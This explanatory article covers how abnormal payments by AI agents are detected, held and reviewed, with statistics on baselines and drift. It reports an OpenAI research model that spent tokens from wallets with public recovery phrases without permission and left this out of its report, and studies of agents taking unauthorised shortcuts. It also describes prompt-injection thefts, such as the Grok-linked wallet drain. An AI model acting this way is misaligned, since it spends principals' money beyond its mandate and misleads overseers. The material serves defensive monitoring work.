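# Detecting, suspending and reviewing abnormal transactions by AI agents

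## What is an agent transaction, and what can go wrong with one?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf. Many agents can now spend money by buying data per request, settling invoices, ordering goods from shops or trading crypto tokens, often without a person confirming each step. An agent transaction is any action by an agent that commits money or creates a contractual obligation, so accepting a supplier's terms counts even if no money moves that day. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the counterparty is the other party to the transaction, such as a shop or another agent.

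Banks and card networks were scoring payments for signs of fraud long before AI agents existed. They learn how a customer usually spends, block some of the payments that look wrong, and send others to staff. Monitoring an agent works in broadly the same way, but an agent may pay many times a minute, and it uses credentials that its principal deliberately gave it. Volumes are uneven so far. Coinbase, the American crypto company, counts more than 100 million machine payments through its own service, most of them presumably tiny. In ordinary retail, agents' share is small but rising. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, cites the department store John Lewis, which puts searches from AI agents at 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

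### From mandate to settlement

A payment begins with a mandate, a record of what the principal authorizes the agent to buy, from whom, up to what sum and until when. Often the mandate is only a sentence typed into a chat and a spending cap in a wallet's settings. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) makes it more formal. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes AP2 as a chain of signed records: an intent mandate for the user's goal and spending cap, a cart mandate for what the agent selected, and a payment mandate for the charge.

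Suppose a small firm lets its agent buy company-registry reports, at up to $50 each and $400 a month, and the agent finds a seller that takes payment over x402. This is an open protocol for machine payments, which Coinbase incubated and which has had its own foundation, under the Linux Foundation, since April 2026. The name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The technical documentation of PayAI, another company that works with the protocol, sets out the same sequence as Coinbase's:

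1. The agent's software requests the report from the seller's server.
2. The server returns the code 402 with a price and the accepted means of payment.
3. The software signs an authorisation that fixes the amount, the recipient, the network and an expiry time, then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The seller's side verifies the signature and starts the transfer on a blockchain, usually through an intermediary known as a facilitator. The money is normally a stablecoin, a token pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The report comes back with a reference to the transfer.

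All of this takes about a second. Nobody can change the amount or the recipient after step 3 without invalidating the signature. This protects the buyer from tampering, but not from having signed the wrong transaction.

A card payment for the same report would go through in stages. The buyer's bank authorises the charge and sets the money aside, the seller captures (collects) it, typically once the goods are on their way, and the seller can later refund it through the same channel. If the buyer disputes the charge, the buyer's bank reverses it (a chargeback), investigates, and resolves the claim within weeks, according to *The Chargeback Gap*, an article by the crypto payments company Spark. The bank can do this because it sits between the parties, and the card network's rules require the seller's side to return the money.

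An ordinary x402 payment has no such stages or bank. The protocol's two everyday schemes are "exact", in which the buyer authorises the advertised price, and "upto", in which the buyer authorises a ceiling and the seller charges for actual use. Coinbase describes payments under both as irreversible once settled. Mohammadkhani and colleagues point out that the buyer's signature and the seller's own accounting entitle the seller to the money, whether or not the seller delivers. So there is no hold (a temporary stop on a transaction) that lapses if the report never arrives. A refund is a new transfer, which the seller can choose not to send.

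That contrast slightly overstates both what x402 lacks and how well cards protect buyers. In 2025, Coinbase and Shopify published an escrow design called the Commerce Payments Protocol. A blockchain contract holds the buyer's money until an operator captures it for the seller, and the buyer can reclaim the money if the hold expires. Extensions now connect that escrow to x402, and Coinbase's own buyer software includes an authorise-and-capture scheme on some networks. Mohammadkhani and colleagues work for XDC AI, which is building on this kind of escrow, so they have an interest in emphasising what plain x402 lacks. Cardholders can dispute a charge, but they may not win. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, warns that banks treat a purchase by an agent as the responsibility of the customer who authorised the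 agent.

Still, the difference determines when a check is useful. An alarm an hour after a card payment can lead to a refund, but an alarm an hour after an x402 payment can only stop the next one. A check on an x402 payment is therefore useful before the agent's software signs, or at the latest before settlement. Coinbase does screen both parties before settlement, against sanctions lists and other risk signals, and the buyer pays nothing if the payment fails the screening. But this screening doesn't establish whether the firm wanted the report.

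### The control loop

Monitoring works as a loop, which a single purchase can illustrate. Suppose the firm's agent normally buys five to ten reports a week at about $4 each, then prepares to pay $38 to a seller it has never used.

The system first records the attempted payment's amount, payee and time, the price the seller quoted, and ideally the instruction that led to the purchase. It then compares this record with a baseline, a description of what is normal for this agent. The $38 payment is within the mandate's $50 limit, but it is nearly ten times the usual amount and the payee is new. That makes it an anomaly, a departure from the baseline, which could be fraud, a mistake or a legitimate new kind of purchase. The system then uses the evidence to calculate a risk score, a number that expresses how suspicious the payment is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system responds. Here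 it places a hold, so the software doesn't sign the payment yet. With stronger evidence, it might suspend the agent, temporarily withdrawing its power to transact.

The system escalates cases it can't settle by rule to a person with authority to decide. In this case, the firm's bookkeeper finds that a colleague had asked for a report on a foreign company. Only a foreign registry sells that report, and it charges more. The bookkeeper releases the payment, and the system stores the outcome so that the next purchase from that registry looks less unusual.

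The learning step is less reliable than it sounds, because bad payments that nobody flags enter the history as normal ones and may be discovered months later or never. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a test set for detecting fraud against agents that spend money, add that a patient counterparty can shift the baseline. If a seller raises the price by a few cents a week, the system learns to treat higher prices as normal.

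The loop also keeps the mandate and the baseline separate, and a monitoring system needs both. The $38 report was permitted but unusual. An agent can also make a purchase that looks routine even though its principal had prohibited it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, proposes three tiers of oversight for agents that deal with one another faster than people can follow. Automated overseers watch activity in real time, enforce basic rules, and flag anomalies that suggest fraud, manipulation or a risk to the whole market. Flagged cases can go to automated adjudicators, which place temporary holds on transactions or accounts while they gather the relevant data. Human experts see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. The scheme also needs a tamper-proof ledger of everything the agents did, and audit trails in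 a standard form, so that investigators can trace a problem to its root cause.

Tomašev and colleagues sketch this design in about a paragraph and report no trial of it. They argue mainly that because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, real-time human oversight will often be impossible and something equally fast has to replace it. The adjudicators fit poorly with x402, because a transaction can be held only before the money has moved. On an irreversible rail, the adjudicators would have to act within the second before settlement, or else freeze the agent's account and accept the loss of the payment that triggered the alarm. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that the records would settle who owes what to whom, only that they would make the question tractable.

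### Counting the errors

A threshold produces two kinds of mistake: bad transactions that go through, and legitimate ones that the system flags. The latter are false positives. Take 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are bad (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

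Recall is the share of bad transactions that the system flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate transactions that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are bad, here 70 of 565, or about 12%. The same detector can therefore seem good or poor depending on which figure its maker quotes. Even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, the bookkeeper would open about eight cases to find one bad payment.

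Precision depends heavily on how rare bad transactions are. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of transactions that are bad,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only 10 of the 10,000 transactions are bad and the detector is as good as before, precision drops from 12% to 1.4%, or one bad payment in about 72 flagged transactions. Anyone can raise recall to 100% by lowering the threshold until the system flags everything. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from a recall figure without its false-positive rate, a complaint Srivastava and Paul also make.

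All of these measures assume that someone can tell which transactions are bad. Suppose an agent pays twice for one report because a connection dropped. Nobody has committed fraud, but the firm would want to know. Srivastava and Paul count such cases separately, as losses, and treat catching one as a success rather than a false positive.

### What goes wrong, by cause

Tomašev and colleagues list seven reasons why an agent might break rules or do damage: faults in the underlying model, faults in the software around it, bad data in the request, malicious users, hacking by other agents, misalignment that arises from interaction between agents, and faulty safeguards. Engineers need such a list to repair an agent. Srivastava and Paul argue that it is more practical for someone watching payments to start by asking who gained, because there are countless ways to mislead an agent but the money moves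 only once, through one payment rail. The gainer may be an outsider, the counterparty, the principal, or nobody.

An outsider usually gains by hijacking the agent. In a hypothetical case from RUSI's commentary, a tiny business has an agent that pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays it without the owner clicking on or approving anything. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection.

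Something similar happened on 4 May 2026 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Bankr, a service whose own agent carries out crypto trades on plain-language instructions, had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account on the social network X. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a disguised message to trick the two agents into transferring 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports Bankr's founder as saying that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's X account controlled it. The payment order therefore came from the account authorised to give it. About 80% of the money was returned, and the rest remained in dispute.

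An impersonator uses the agent's credentials without needing the agent, and from outside this can be hard to tell apart from manipulation of the agent. Two weeks after the Grok incident, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, and some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. In Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, the founder of the security firm SlowMist attributes the breach to manipulation of the agent. One victim found no sign of a strange login and suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. The payments would have had valid signatures under either explanation. Bankr halted all transactions and promised to reimburse the losses.

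An agent can also exceed its mandate without an attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case from 26 June 2026, when an internal research model at OpenAI was working on a crypto trading app. The model had been told to get the code running on a test network, where transactions carry small fees, but it had no funded wallet and no permission to spend. After failing to get free test tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (in effect, passwords) were public, and paid the fees from one that held enough tokens. In its logged reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its final report.

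The tokens had little real value, so the loss was small, but the incident is more troubling as evidence about monitoring. OpenAI found it three months later, on 25 September, in an audit of old runs. A system that relied on the agent's own account of its purchases would have had nothing to check that account against.

Even with complete records, an agent can breach its mandate without anyone who handles the payment being able to tell. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The shop's record shows an order through the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The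 shop received a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks before, and the instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems.

A dishonest principal can exploit the same gap. Someone who wanted the shirt but has since changed their mind can claim that the agent acted without permission, and the shop can't prove otherwise. Customers already often disown card purchases. Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks* cites Mastercard figures of 261 million disputes in 2025, over 45% of them from customers disputing legitimate purchases. Srivastava and Paul expect this to become the dominant fraud wherever agents pay by a method that allows chargebacks, because nothing currently records what the principal delegated. Their prediction is plausible, but they have no agent traffic of that kind to test it on. If they are right, reversible payments would protect buyers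 from one risk but expose sellers to false disputes.

An agent can also make a mistake. In February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a novelty token to a stranger on X. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the transfer was worth roughly $250,000 at the time and was 1,000 times what the bot had intended, and attributes it to a software bug. ForkLog, a crypto news site, adds that the stranger had asked for money for a sick uncle, and that the bot later wrote that it had meant to send $4. The two accounts conflict, since a thousandth of the transfer would have been about $250. The stranger's request also means that the case may have involved an adversary. On either account, comparing the transfer with the intended amount would have caught the error.

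Duplicate payment is probably a far more common error. Coinbase warns that a buyer may pay twice if an x402 payment is still pending and the agent's software creates a new one instead of checking on the old one. Srivastava and Paul measured a settlement failure rate of 20.3% in real traffic. In their simulation based on that traffic, agents retry 70% of failed payments, and 65% of those retries pay twice because they don't reuse the identifier that marks them as the same request.

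### The genuine seller who charges too much

The remaining cause is a real seller who delivers a real service but takes more than the agreed price. Srivastava and Paul built their benchmark around this case. To show why it is so hard to detect, they divide the evidence about a payment into five observation levels. Each level includes some evidence available from a single request and some that requires a stored history.

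| Level | Visible in one request | Visible only with a history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | planted instructions, stated intent, where a text came from | drift in reasoning, repeated plans to evade a limit |
| Wire (the payment message) | amount, payee, category, retry identifier | pace of spending, the agent's usual amounts, split sums |
| Settlement rail | whether the payment settled, the receipt | failure rates, delays |
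| Counterparty | whether price and payee are as expected now | price drift, reliability, age |
| Principal | whether this agent has authority for this action | total spending, remaining budget, the principal's other agents |

No single party sees all five levels. Srivastava and Paul say that a level has "jurisdiction" over an attack if evidence of the attack can appear there at all. For example, if someone swaps the seller's payment address in transit, the evidence appears in the network traffic but not in the agent's reasoning, because the agent never learns of the swap. A tool that reads only the reasoning can't detect this attack, however good the tool is.

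The benchmark contains twenty classes of bad behaviour in four families. The six structural classes break an explicit rule, such as by exceeding a payment limit or paying a substituted payee. In the four evasive classes, every payment is within policy and only the pattern of payments reveals the problem, as when an agent splits a large sum into small ones. Four classes concern the agent itself, including obeying a planted instruction and doing something other than what its reasoning states. In the six fraud classes, the counterparty is who it claims to be but behaves dishonestly: overcharging, charging different buyers different prices, inventing fees, adding fees one at a time, provoking repeat payments, or delivering a cheaper tier of service at full price. The benchmark includes the last of these as a control because it is not visible at any of the five levels.

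These families only partly cover the causes above. No class represents a principal who disowns a purchase, and no detector in the benchmark scores evidence from the principal's level, where the forbidden shirt would show up. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, an agent payments company. Their sessions are synthetic, based on prices and failure rates from production data, though 81.6% of the real payments came from one agent.

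Suppose the registry seller lists its report at $4 but charges the firm's agent $5.20, 30% more. The domain belongs to the seller, the payment address is correct, the signature is valid, and nobody has planted an instruction. The amount is far below the $50 limit, and the report arrives. Every check on the payee's identity rightly passes, because the seller has not misrepresented who it is. Checking the agent's identity doesn't expose the overcharge either, because the intended party holds the credential.

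The obvious remedy is to check the price instead. The trouble is that honest prices move as well. In the benchmark's clean traffic 14.6% of purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, and 4.8% cost more than 1.45 times. A threshold low enough to catch a 30% overcharge with some margin, at 1.15, would therefore flag about one honest purchase in seven. At 1.45 the flags become bearable and the $5.20 report goes through. (The detectors that Srivastava and Paul tested did no better than chance on overcharging.)

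A reference from outside the transaction, such as the price that the seller advertises to everybody, could help tell the two apart. A patient seller can gradually shift one agent's baseline until $5.20 falls within it, but to shift the public price, the seller would have to charge every buyer more. Checkout systems that tie a quote to a particular order also help, because the wallet can compare the order with the quote before any money moves. The bare price in a 402 response doesn't allow that comparison.

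## How is an agent's normal behaviour established?

The $38 registry report looked odd because the firm's agent usually paid about $4. A monitoring system can establish what is normal from what the mandate permits, what this agent has done before, and what similar agents do. These sources can easily conflict. A $45 foreign report may be within the mandate, unprecedented for this agent, and routine for other agents that buy foreign reports.

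### Permission, habit and peers

The mandate exists before the agent's first purchase, and it is the only one of the three that records what the principal wanted. But its limits tend to be loose, so the agent's own history is a tighter guide to normal behaviour. Srivastava and Paul, for example, give each simulated agent a limit between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spend, so a hijacked agent could double every payment without breaching it.

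An agent's history can't replace its mandate, because the agent may habitually overstep its authority. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 648 tasks that they could finish within their authority, each with a tempting shortcut outside it. Although nobody attacked the agents, the models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs, and each model's rate barely changed when the test was repeated. The tasks didn't force this, since on 86% of them at least one run succeeded without an unauthorised step. A baseline learned from such an agent would treat the overstepping as normal. The study was a stress test of access to data and tools, and of how far and how long an agent pursues a task, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overspend.

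Comparing an agent with its peers is mainly useful while the agent has little history of its own. It can also show that a change affects all of them, for instance when a registry raises its prices for everyone.

The big cloud companies base their monitoring mostly on each agent's own history. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, for example, monitors the identities agents use to sign in. It works out each agent's normal activity, then flags an agent that tries to access unfamiliar resources or signs in far more often than usual. According to Microsoft's documentation, all of these detections run offline, so they can't stop a payment that settles in a second. They also cover sign-ins and access, so they may miss an abnormal payment if both look normal.

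Amazon Web Services (AWS) similarly advises operators, in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, to choose measurements that suit the agent's job, such as outbound emails for a customer-support agent or commands executed for a coding agent. For a purchasing agent, a suitable measurement might be the number of new payees per week. AWS recommends limits that adapt to normal variation rather than fixed limits. It also warns that switching on anomaly detection before establishing a baseline produces too many false positives or misses real problems.

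### What to record, and under whose name

Six quantities cover most of what a payment can reveal about an agent's habits:

| Quantity | What the system stores | A departure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | each payment and the usual spread | a $38 report among $4 reports |
| Rate | payments per minute, hour and day | a retry loop |
| Counterparty | payees, their payment addresses, date of first payment | a new payee, or an old one with a new address |
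| Category | the kind of goods or service | a data-buying agent that orders gift cards |
| Price against quote | amount paid divided by price asked | an overcharge or added fee |
| Order of actions | the steps that led to the payment | a payment with no search or price check before it |

An operator can record the order of an agent's actions without access to its reasoning or prompts. *TraceAegis* (2025), a design for detecting abnormal agent behaviour, logs the agent's calls to outside tools at the network gateway. The log contains each tool's input and output and the sequence of calls.

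Two more fields are useful and easy to record. Srivastava and Paul attach a fingerprint to each intended purchase, because a duplicate charge and a genuine repeat order otherwise have the same amount, service and timing. They also record whether each piece of text reached the agent from the user, a tool, a knowledge base or its memory. Without that record, nobody can check whether a planted instruction caused a payment.

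All of this history should be kept for each agent rather than for each session (one continuous stretch of work), because sessions often go unrecorded. In the production data behind Agentic Commerce Bench, 100% of settlements carried an agent identifier and 0.47% carried a session identifier. A history that restarts with each session would also miss slow changes, such as a seller adding a few cents every week. When Srivastava and Paul scored their detectors both ways on synthetic traffic, the results agreed to three decimal places, so keeping history by agent did not worsen detection there.

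A wallet address is a poor substitute for an agent identifier. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, over 280 days to June 2026. About 73% of paying wallets were active on only one day, too briefly to show a pattern of behaviour. Some operators ran hundreds of wallets each, so a separate baseline for each wallet would treat one customer as many.

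### Why profiles of people misfire

Many banks' fraud tools look for signs that a machine, not the customer, is making the payment. In Banker & Tradesman, a trade newspaper, Sheryl Shinn of Hometown Financial Group describes authentication that checks typing cadence and mouse movements and blocks a transaction that seems to come from a bot. An agent paying through a software interface has no typing cadence, so its legitimate payments look like the bot transactions the tool is meant to block.

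Speed has the same problem. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* notes that a person can't make hundreds of transactions in a few seconds, but an authorised agent can. It adds that the industry has no baseline for normal agent behaviour yet, because the data behind today's models contain no agent customers. This gap is real, though FICO has a commercial reason to stress it, because the fraud-detection software it sells learns each customer's pattern separately.

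Ling and colleagues found that several classic signs of fake activity are ordinary among agents. Identical tiny payments would look scripted on an exchange, but an agent that pays $0.001 per request makes one with every request. Funding many wallets from one source is also a standard warning sign, but companies that run wallets for agents routinely do it.

A payment at 3 a.m. is weak evidence of abnormal behaviour for agents in general, but it may be a useful warning about an agent that has only ever bought things during office hours. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each wallet's payments followed a daily cycle, on a scale where 0 means a flat rate around the clock. Among wallets that made at least 50 payments, the median was 0.79 for those paying publicly advertised services, 0.12 for those in operators' own clusters and 0.08 for those whose payments were provably circular. The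 first group probably follows a daily cycle because many agents work when a person gives them something to do.

### From a history to a score

Suppose an agent that orders office supplies has made nine payments: $22, $28, $30, $36, $40, $44, $50, $53 and $61. The median, or middle value, is $40. The distances from $40 range from nothing to $21, and the median of those distances is $10. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The robust score of a new payment *x* is

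robust score = 0.6745 × (*x* − median) / MAD.

A $130 payment scores 0.6745 × 90 / 10 = 6.07. In bell-shaped data, the MAD is about 0.6745 of a standard deviation, so this payment is roughly six standard deviations above the median. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) suggests treating scores above 3.5 or below −3.5 as outliers.

The more common score uses the mean and the standard deviation, and a single bad payment in the history can distort both. Suppose nobody catches the $130 payment and it is added to the other nine. The mean rises from about $40 to $49, and the standard deviation from about $13 to $31. A second $130 payment is now only 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, below the usual limit of 3. The robust score of that second payment is still 5.2, because the median and MAD have moved only to $42 and $11.50. According to Oracle's *Modified Z-Score*,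 the ordinary score also never flags an outlier in a dataset of fewer than about a dozen values.

If an agent pays exactly $0.001 for more than half its purchases, the MAD is zero and the robust score can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the MAD. An operator can set a minimum MAD, say 10% of the median, but a 30% overcharge then scores only 2.0 and passes.

Skewed spending causes false alarms. If an agent's payments are $1, $2, $4, $8, $16, $32 and $64, the $64 payment scores 5.4 even though it fits the pattern. Iglewicz and Hoaglin caution that skewed data produce apparent outliers when an analyst assumes a bell curve. Applying the formula to the logarithms of the amounts lowers the score to 1.0, but it also makes a large theft look less unusual.

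Spending may also follow the calendar, with rent and invoices paid at the end of the month. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series*, a set of lecture notes, recommends calculating a separate score for each season, since 75°F is normal over a whole year but unusual in January. Payments could similarly have separate month-end and mid-month baselines, though each would be based on less data.

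Volume matters too. By Iglewicz and Hoaglin's arithmetic, a value at least three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.135% in a single draw from a bell curve, but 12.6% of appearing somewhere in 100 draws. For an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day, the same calculation gives about 74%. A busy agent will produce high scores honestly, so a single score is a reason to look closer. (How a system combines scores on several quantities is a matter for the detector.)

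### The agent with no history

A new agent has nothing to compare with. The usual remedy is to start from what its peers do and shift towards the agent's own record as payments accumulate:

baseline mean = *w* × own mean + (1 − *w*) × peer mean, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the number of payments the agent has made, and *k* is the number at which its own average gets the same weight as its peers' average. Suppose the agent has made 5 payments averaging $60, its peers average $40, and the operator has set *k* at 20. Then *w* is 5/25, or 0.2, and the baseline is 0.2 × $60 + 0.8 × $40 = $44. If the agent's payments continue to average $60, the baseline reaches $50 after 20 payments and about $57 after 100. A small *k* suits agents that differ a lot from one another, because the peer average is a poorer guide to what each one spends.

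An unrepresentative peer average makes the blend unreliable, and at present this is a serious problem. Ling and colleagues classed 85% of the x402 payments they studied as internal, meaning the money moved between wallets in one linked cluster or back to the same wallet. The 112 busiest paying wallets made just over half of all payments, and when wallets are grouped by operator, just three operators account for that share. A raw average would therefore mostly describe those three operators' scripts.

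An operator can exclude internal payments and weight each remaining customer equally when calculating a peer average, but this may leave very few peers. Srivastava and Paul had production payments from only six agents, and one of the six dominated those payments. With so few peers, an agent's mandate is a better guide to its normal behaviour than any peer average.

A payment system can't refuse every agent that has no payment history, because, as Srivastava and Paul point out, that describes every new customer. Their software offers a trial mode that scores payments without blocking them and keeps the records for fitting a baseline later. Bad payments go through during the trial and become part of "normal" unless someone checks them. A low spending cap for the first few weeks limits the damage but also holds up some legitimate large orders.

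### When the model, prompt or task changes

A long history is useful only while the agent remains much the same. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiments with three AI models shopping in a mock online store in early August and again in late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 chose in much the same way both times, but Gemini 2.5 Flash developed a stronger preference for products in the top row.

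A new version of the model had a much larger effect. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points and one washing machine's fell by nearly 26, although the products and their prices were the same. An upgrade like that could look to a monitor as if someone had taken over the agent.

A few words in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much. Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore a product's position on the page and added that the user was price sensitive. A 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by about 18% under GPT-4.1's default prompt and by 165% under the new one. The instruction about position had little effect on price sensitivity by itself, so the sentence about price caused nearly all of the increase.

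Operators know when they edit a prompt, but they may not know when the model changes. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models without changing their names. In a study Kaplan reviews, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

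Asking the agent whether it still follows the rules doesn't help. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules, then pressed them in 5,760 runs to break workplace rules. Swapping one model for another changed the rate of compliant decisions by 3.3 percentage points in one pair and 2.5 in another, while the third pair showed no clear difference. Repeating the test on an unchanged model moved the rate by less than one point. Every model had promised strong compliance before every run. The shifts are small, and the 2.5-point one barely exceeds the margin of error, but the agents' statements about themselves reflected none of them. Kang and colleagues recommend testing an agent's actions before switching models.

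For such a test, the operator can use a measure from *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely. It is the share of fixed test requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. If the operator replays 200 past purchase requests without spending money, and only one of the two versions buys in 14 of them, the measure is 7%.

Whether 7% is a lot depends on how consistent the old version was. Kaplan therefore recommends first comparing a model with itself, which is called a null test. In work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that Kaplan cites, 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively, when asked again. The measure also misses changes within an outcome, such as when an agent still buys but from a more expensive shop, so the operator should also compare amounts and payees.

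Once a change is confirmed, the strictest remedy is to rebuild the baseline from scratch. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for overseeing agents, requires the operator to suspend the agent when its provider releases a new model version, discard the old baseline, clear the stored behaviour, and build and validate a new baseline before reinstating the agent. This avoids comparing the new version with the old one's behaviour. But the firm can't use its purchasing agent during the suspension, and the agent returns without its earlier history. The remedy also works only if someone notices the release.

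A milder approach is to treat the old version as a peer. The system resets *n* to zero in the blending formula and uses the old baseline as the peer mean, so the baseline gradually comes to reflect the new version's payments. This keeps the agent working, but it raises false alarms for a while if the new version shops differently. The same method suits a change of task, provided that the principal also updates the mandate. Otherwise the monitor can't distinguish an agent doing a new task from one that has strayed from its old task.

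Some researchers think that agents also drift without any such change, through long use alone. *Agent Drift* (2026) puts the median onset at 73 interactions, but that figure comes from a simulation. *ContextEcho* (2026) has better evidence, from 57 long coding sessions contributed by 29 donors. It reports that models don't reliably keep their trained assistant manner through such sessions, but it only measures how the agents talk. None of these studies measures how a deployed agent's spending changes over time, which matters most for monitoring payments.

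### A baseline that absorbs bad behaviour

Prices and needs change, so a baseline has to keep learning. A common method is exponentially weighted updating:

new baseline = old baseline + *α* × (new payment − old baseline).

With *α* at 0.1, a $50 payment moves a $40 baseline to $41. Each later payment reduces the weight of earlier ones by a tenth, so a payment loses half its weight after about seven more. The system needs to store only one number per quantity and adapts quickly.

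A patient seller can exploit that speed. Suppose the registry seller starts from an honest $4, and the system accepts anything up to 15% above the baseline. If the seller always charges the maximum, the baseline rises by 1.5% with each purchase, and the system accepts the $5.20 report by the tenth. If the system had instead used a plain average of 100 earlier $4 purchases and all later ones, the seller would have needed about 130 purchases to reach that price.

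Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied this trade-off for detectors that measure distance from an average. When the detector remembers a fixed number of observations, the number an attacker must add grows in proportion to how far they want to move the average. With unlimited memory it grows exponentially, but the detector adapts poorly to legitimate changes in behaviour. They also prove that an attacker who controls a limited share of the data can move the average only so far. An operator can impose such a limit by capping how much any one seller contributes to the baseline, though this hardly helps an agent that buys everything from one seller rather than from dozens.

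Another defence against gradual drift is to keep a fixed copy of the baseline. One detector in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) compares a moving average of prediction errors with a baseline frozen before the drift began. In the registry example, an alarm set at 10% above the frozen $4 would go off after the seventh purchase. A legitimate price rise of the same size would also set it off, and someone would then have to decide whether to renew the frozen copy. Any early payments that went beyond the mandate would become part of the baseline. An operator should therefore check those payments against the mandate before freezing it, given how persistently the agents tested by Cao and colleagues overstepped.

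A system can also wait to learn from a flagged payment until a person has reviewed it. Legitimate new purchases then keep triggering alarms until they are reviewed, and the system still learns from bad payments that nobody flagged. Mistakes in the review can also weaken detection. Microsoft gives administrators two ways to clear a flagged agent: "confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "dismiss risk" closes the case and lets similar activity raise an alarm again. An administrator who wrongly confirms a bad payment as safe therefore makes the system less likely to flag similar payments.

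## How is an abnormal transaction detected in real time?

No single method catches every abnormal payment, so an operator needs several. A fixed rule needs only the payment request and the mandate. An outlier score also needs the agent's baseline, and other methods need examples of past fraud, records of other agents' payments, or the agent's reasoning. The methods that need the most evidence also tend to be the slowest, which is a problem when a payment settles in about a second.

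### Fixed rules on one request

Before the agent's software signs a payment, a rule-based check compares the request with stored values. Four rules would cover most of the mandate of the firm that buys registry reports:

1. Limit: the report costs no more than $50, and the month's total stays within $400.
2. Payee: the payment address matches the one on record for this seller.
3. Scope: the purchase is company-registry data and nothing else.
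4. Duplicate: the agent hasn't already paid for this request.

Checking a payment against the agent's spending limits takes a handful of comparisons. As a rough guide to speed, *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu and Guo, 2026) reports a time of 0.4 milliseconds for a filter that searches an agent's text for suspicious words. If the agent makes payments in parallel, the system needs to reserve the amount of each payment against the monthly cap before it checks the next one. Otherwise, if $40 of the cap remains and two $30 payments arrive together, both will pass.

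The duplicate rule relies on an idempotency key, an identifier that marks a retry as the same request. If the agent's software reuses the key, the system recognises the retry and doesn't pay again. If it creates a new key, the rule has to use the fingerprint of the intended purchase instead. Srivastava and Paul keep these two identifiers separate for that reason, as bank payment messages do. Neither identifier shows whether a seller provoked the retry or a connection dropped, but the firm would want to stop the second payment either way.

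Such simple rules may prevent a large share of losses. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine fell for a seller's trap at least once, and 79% of these cases were repeat charges or quotes above the list price. A duplicate rule would address the repeat charges, and comparing quotes with the seller's public price list would address the inflated quotes. The 79% partly reflects which traps the benchmark contains, so it isn't an estimate of how real sellers cheat.

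Rules that check a single request can also "fail closed", as Srivastava and Paul put it. If the record of approved payees is unavailable, the system can safely refuse the payment. A detector that depends on a customer's history can't safely refuse every payment when that history is missing, because new customers have none.

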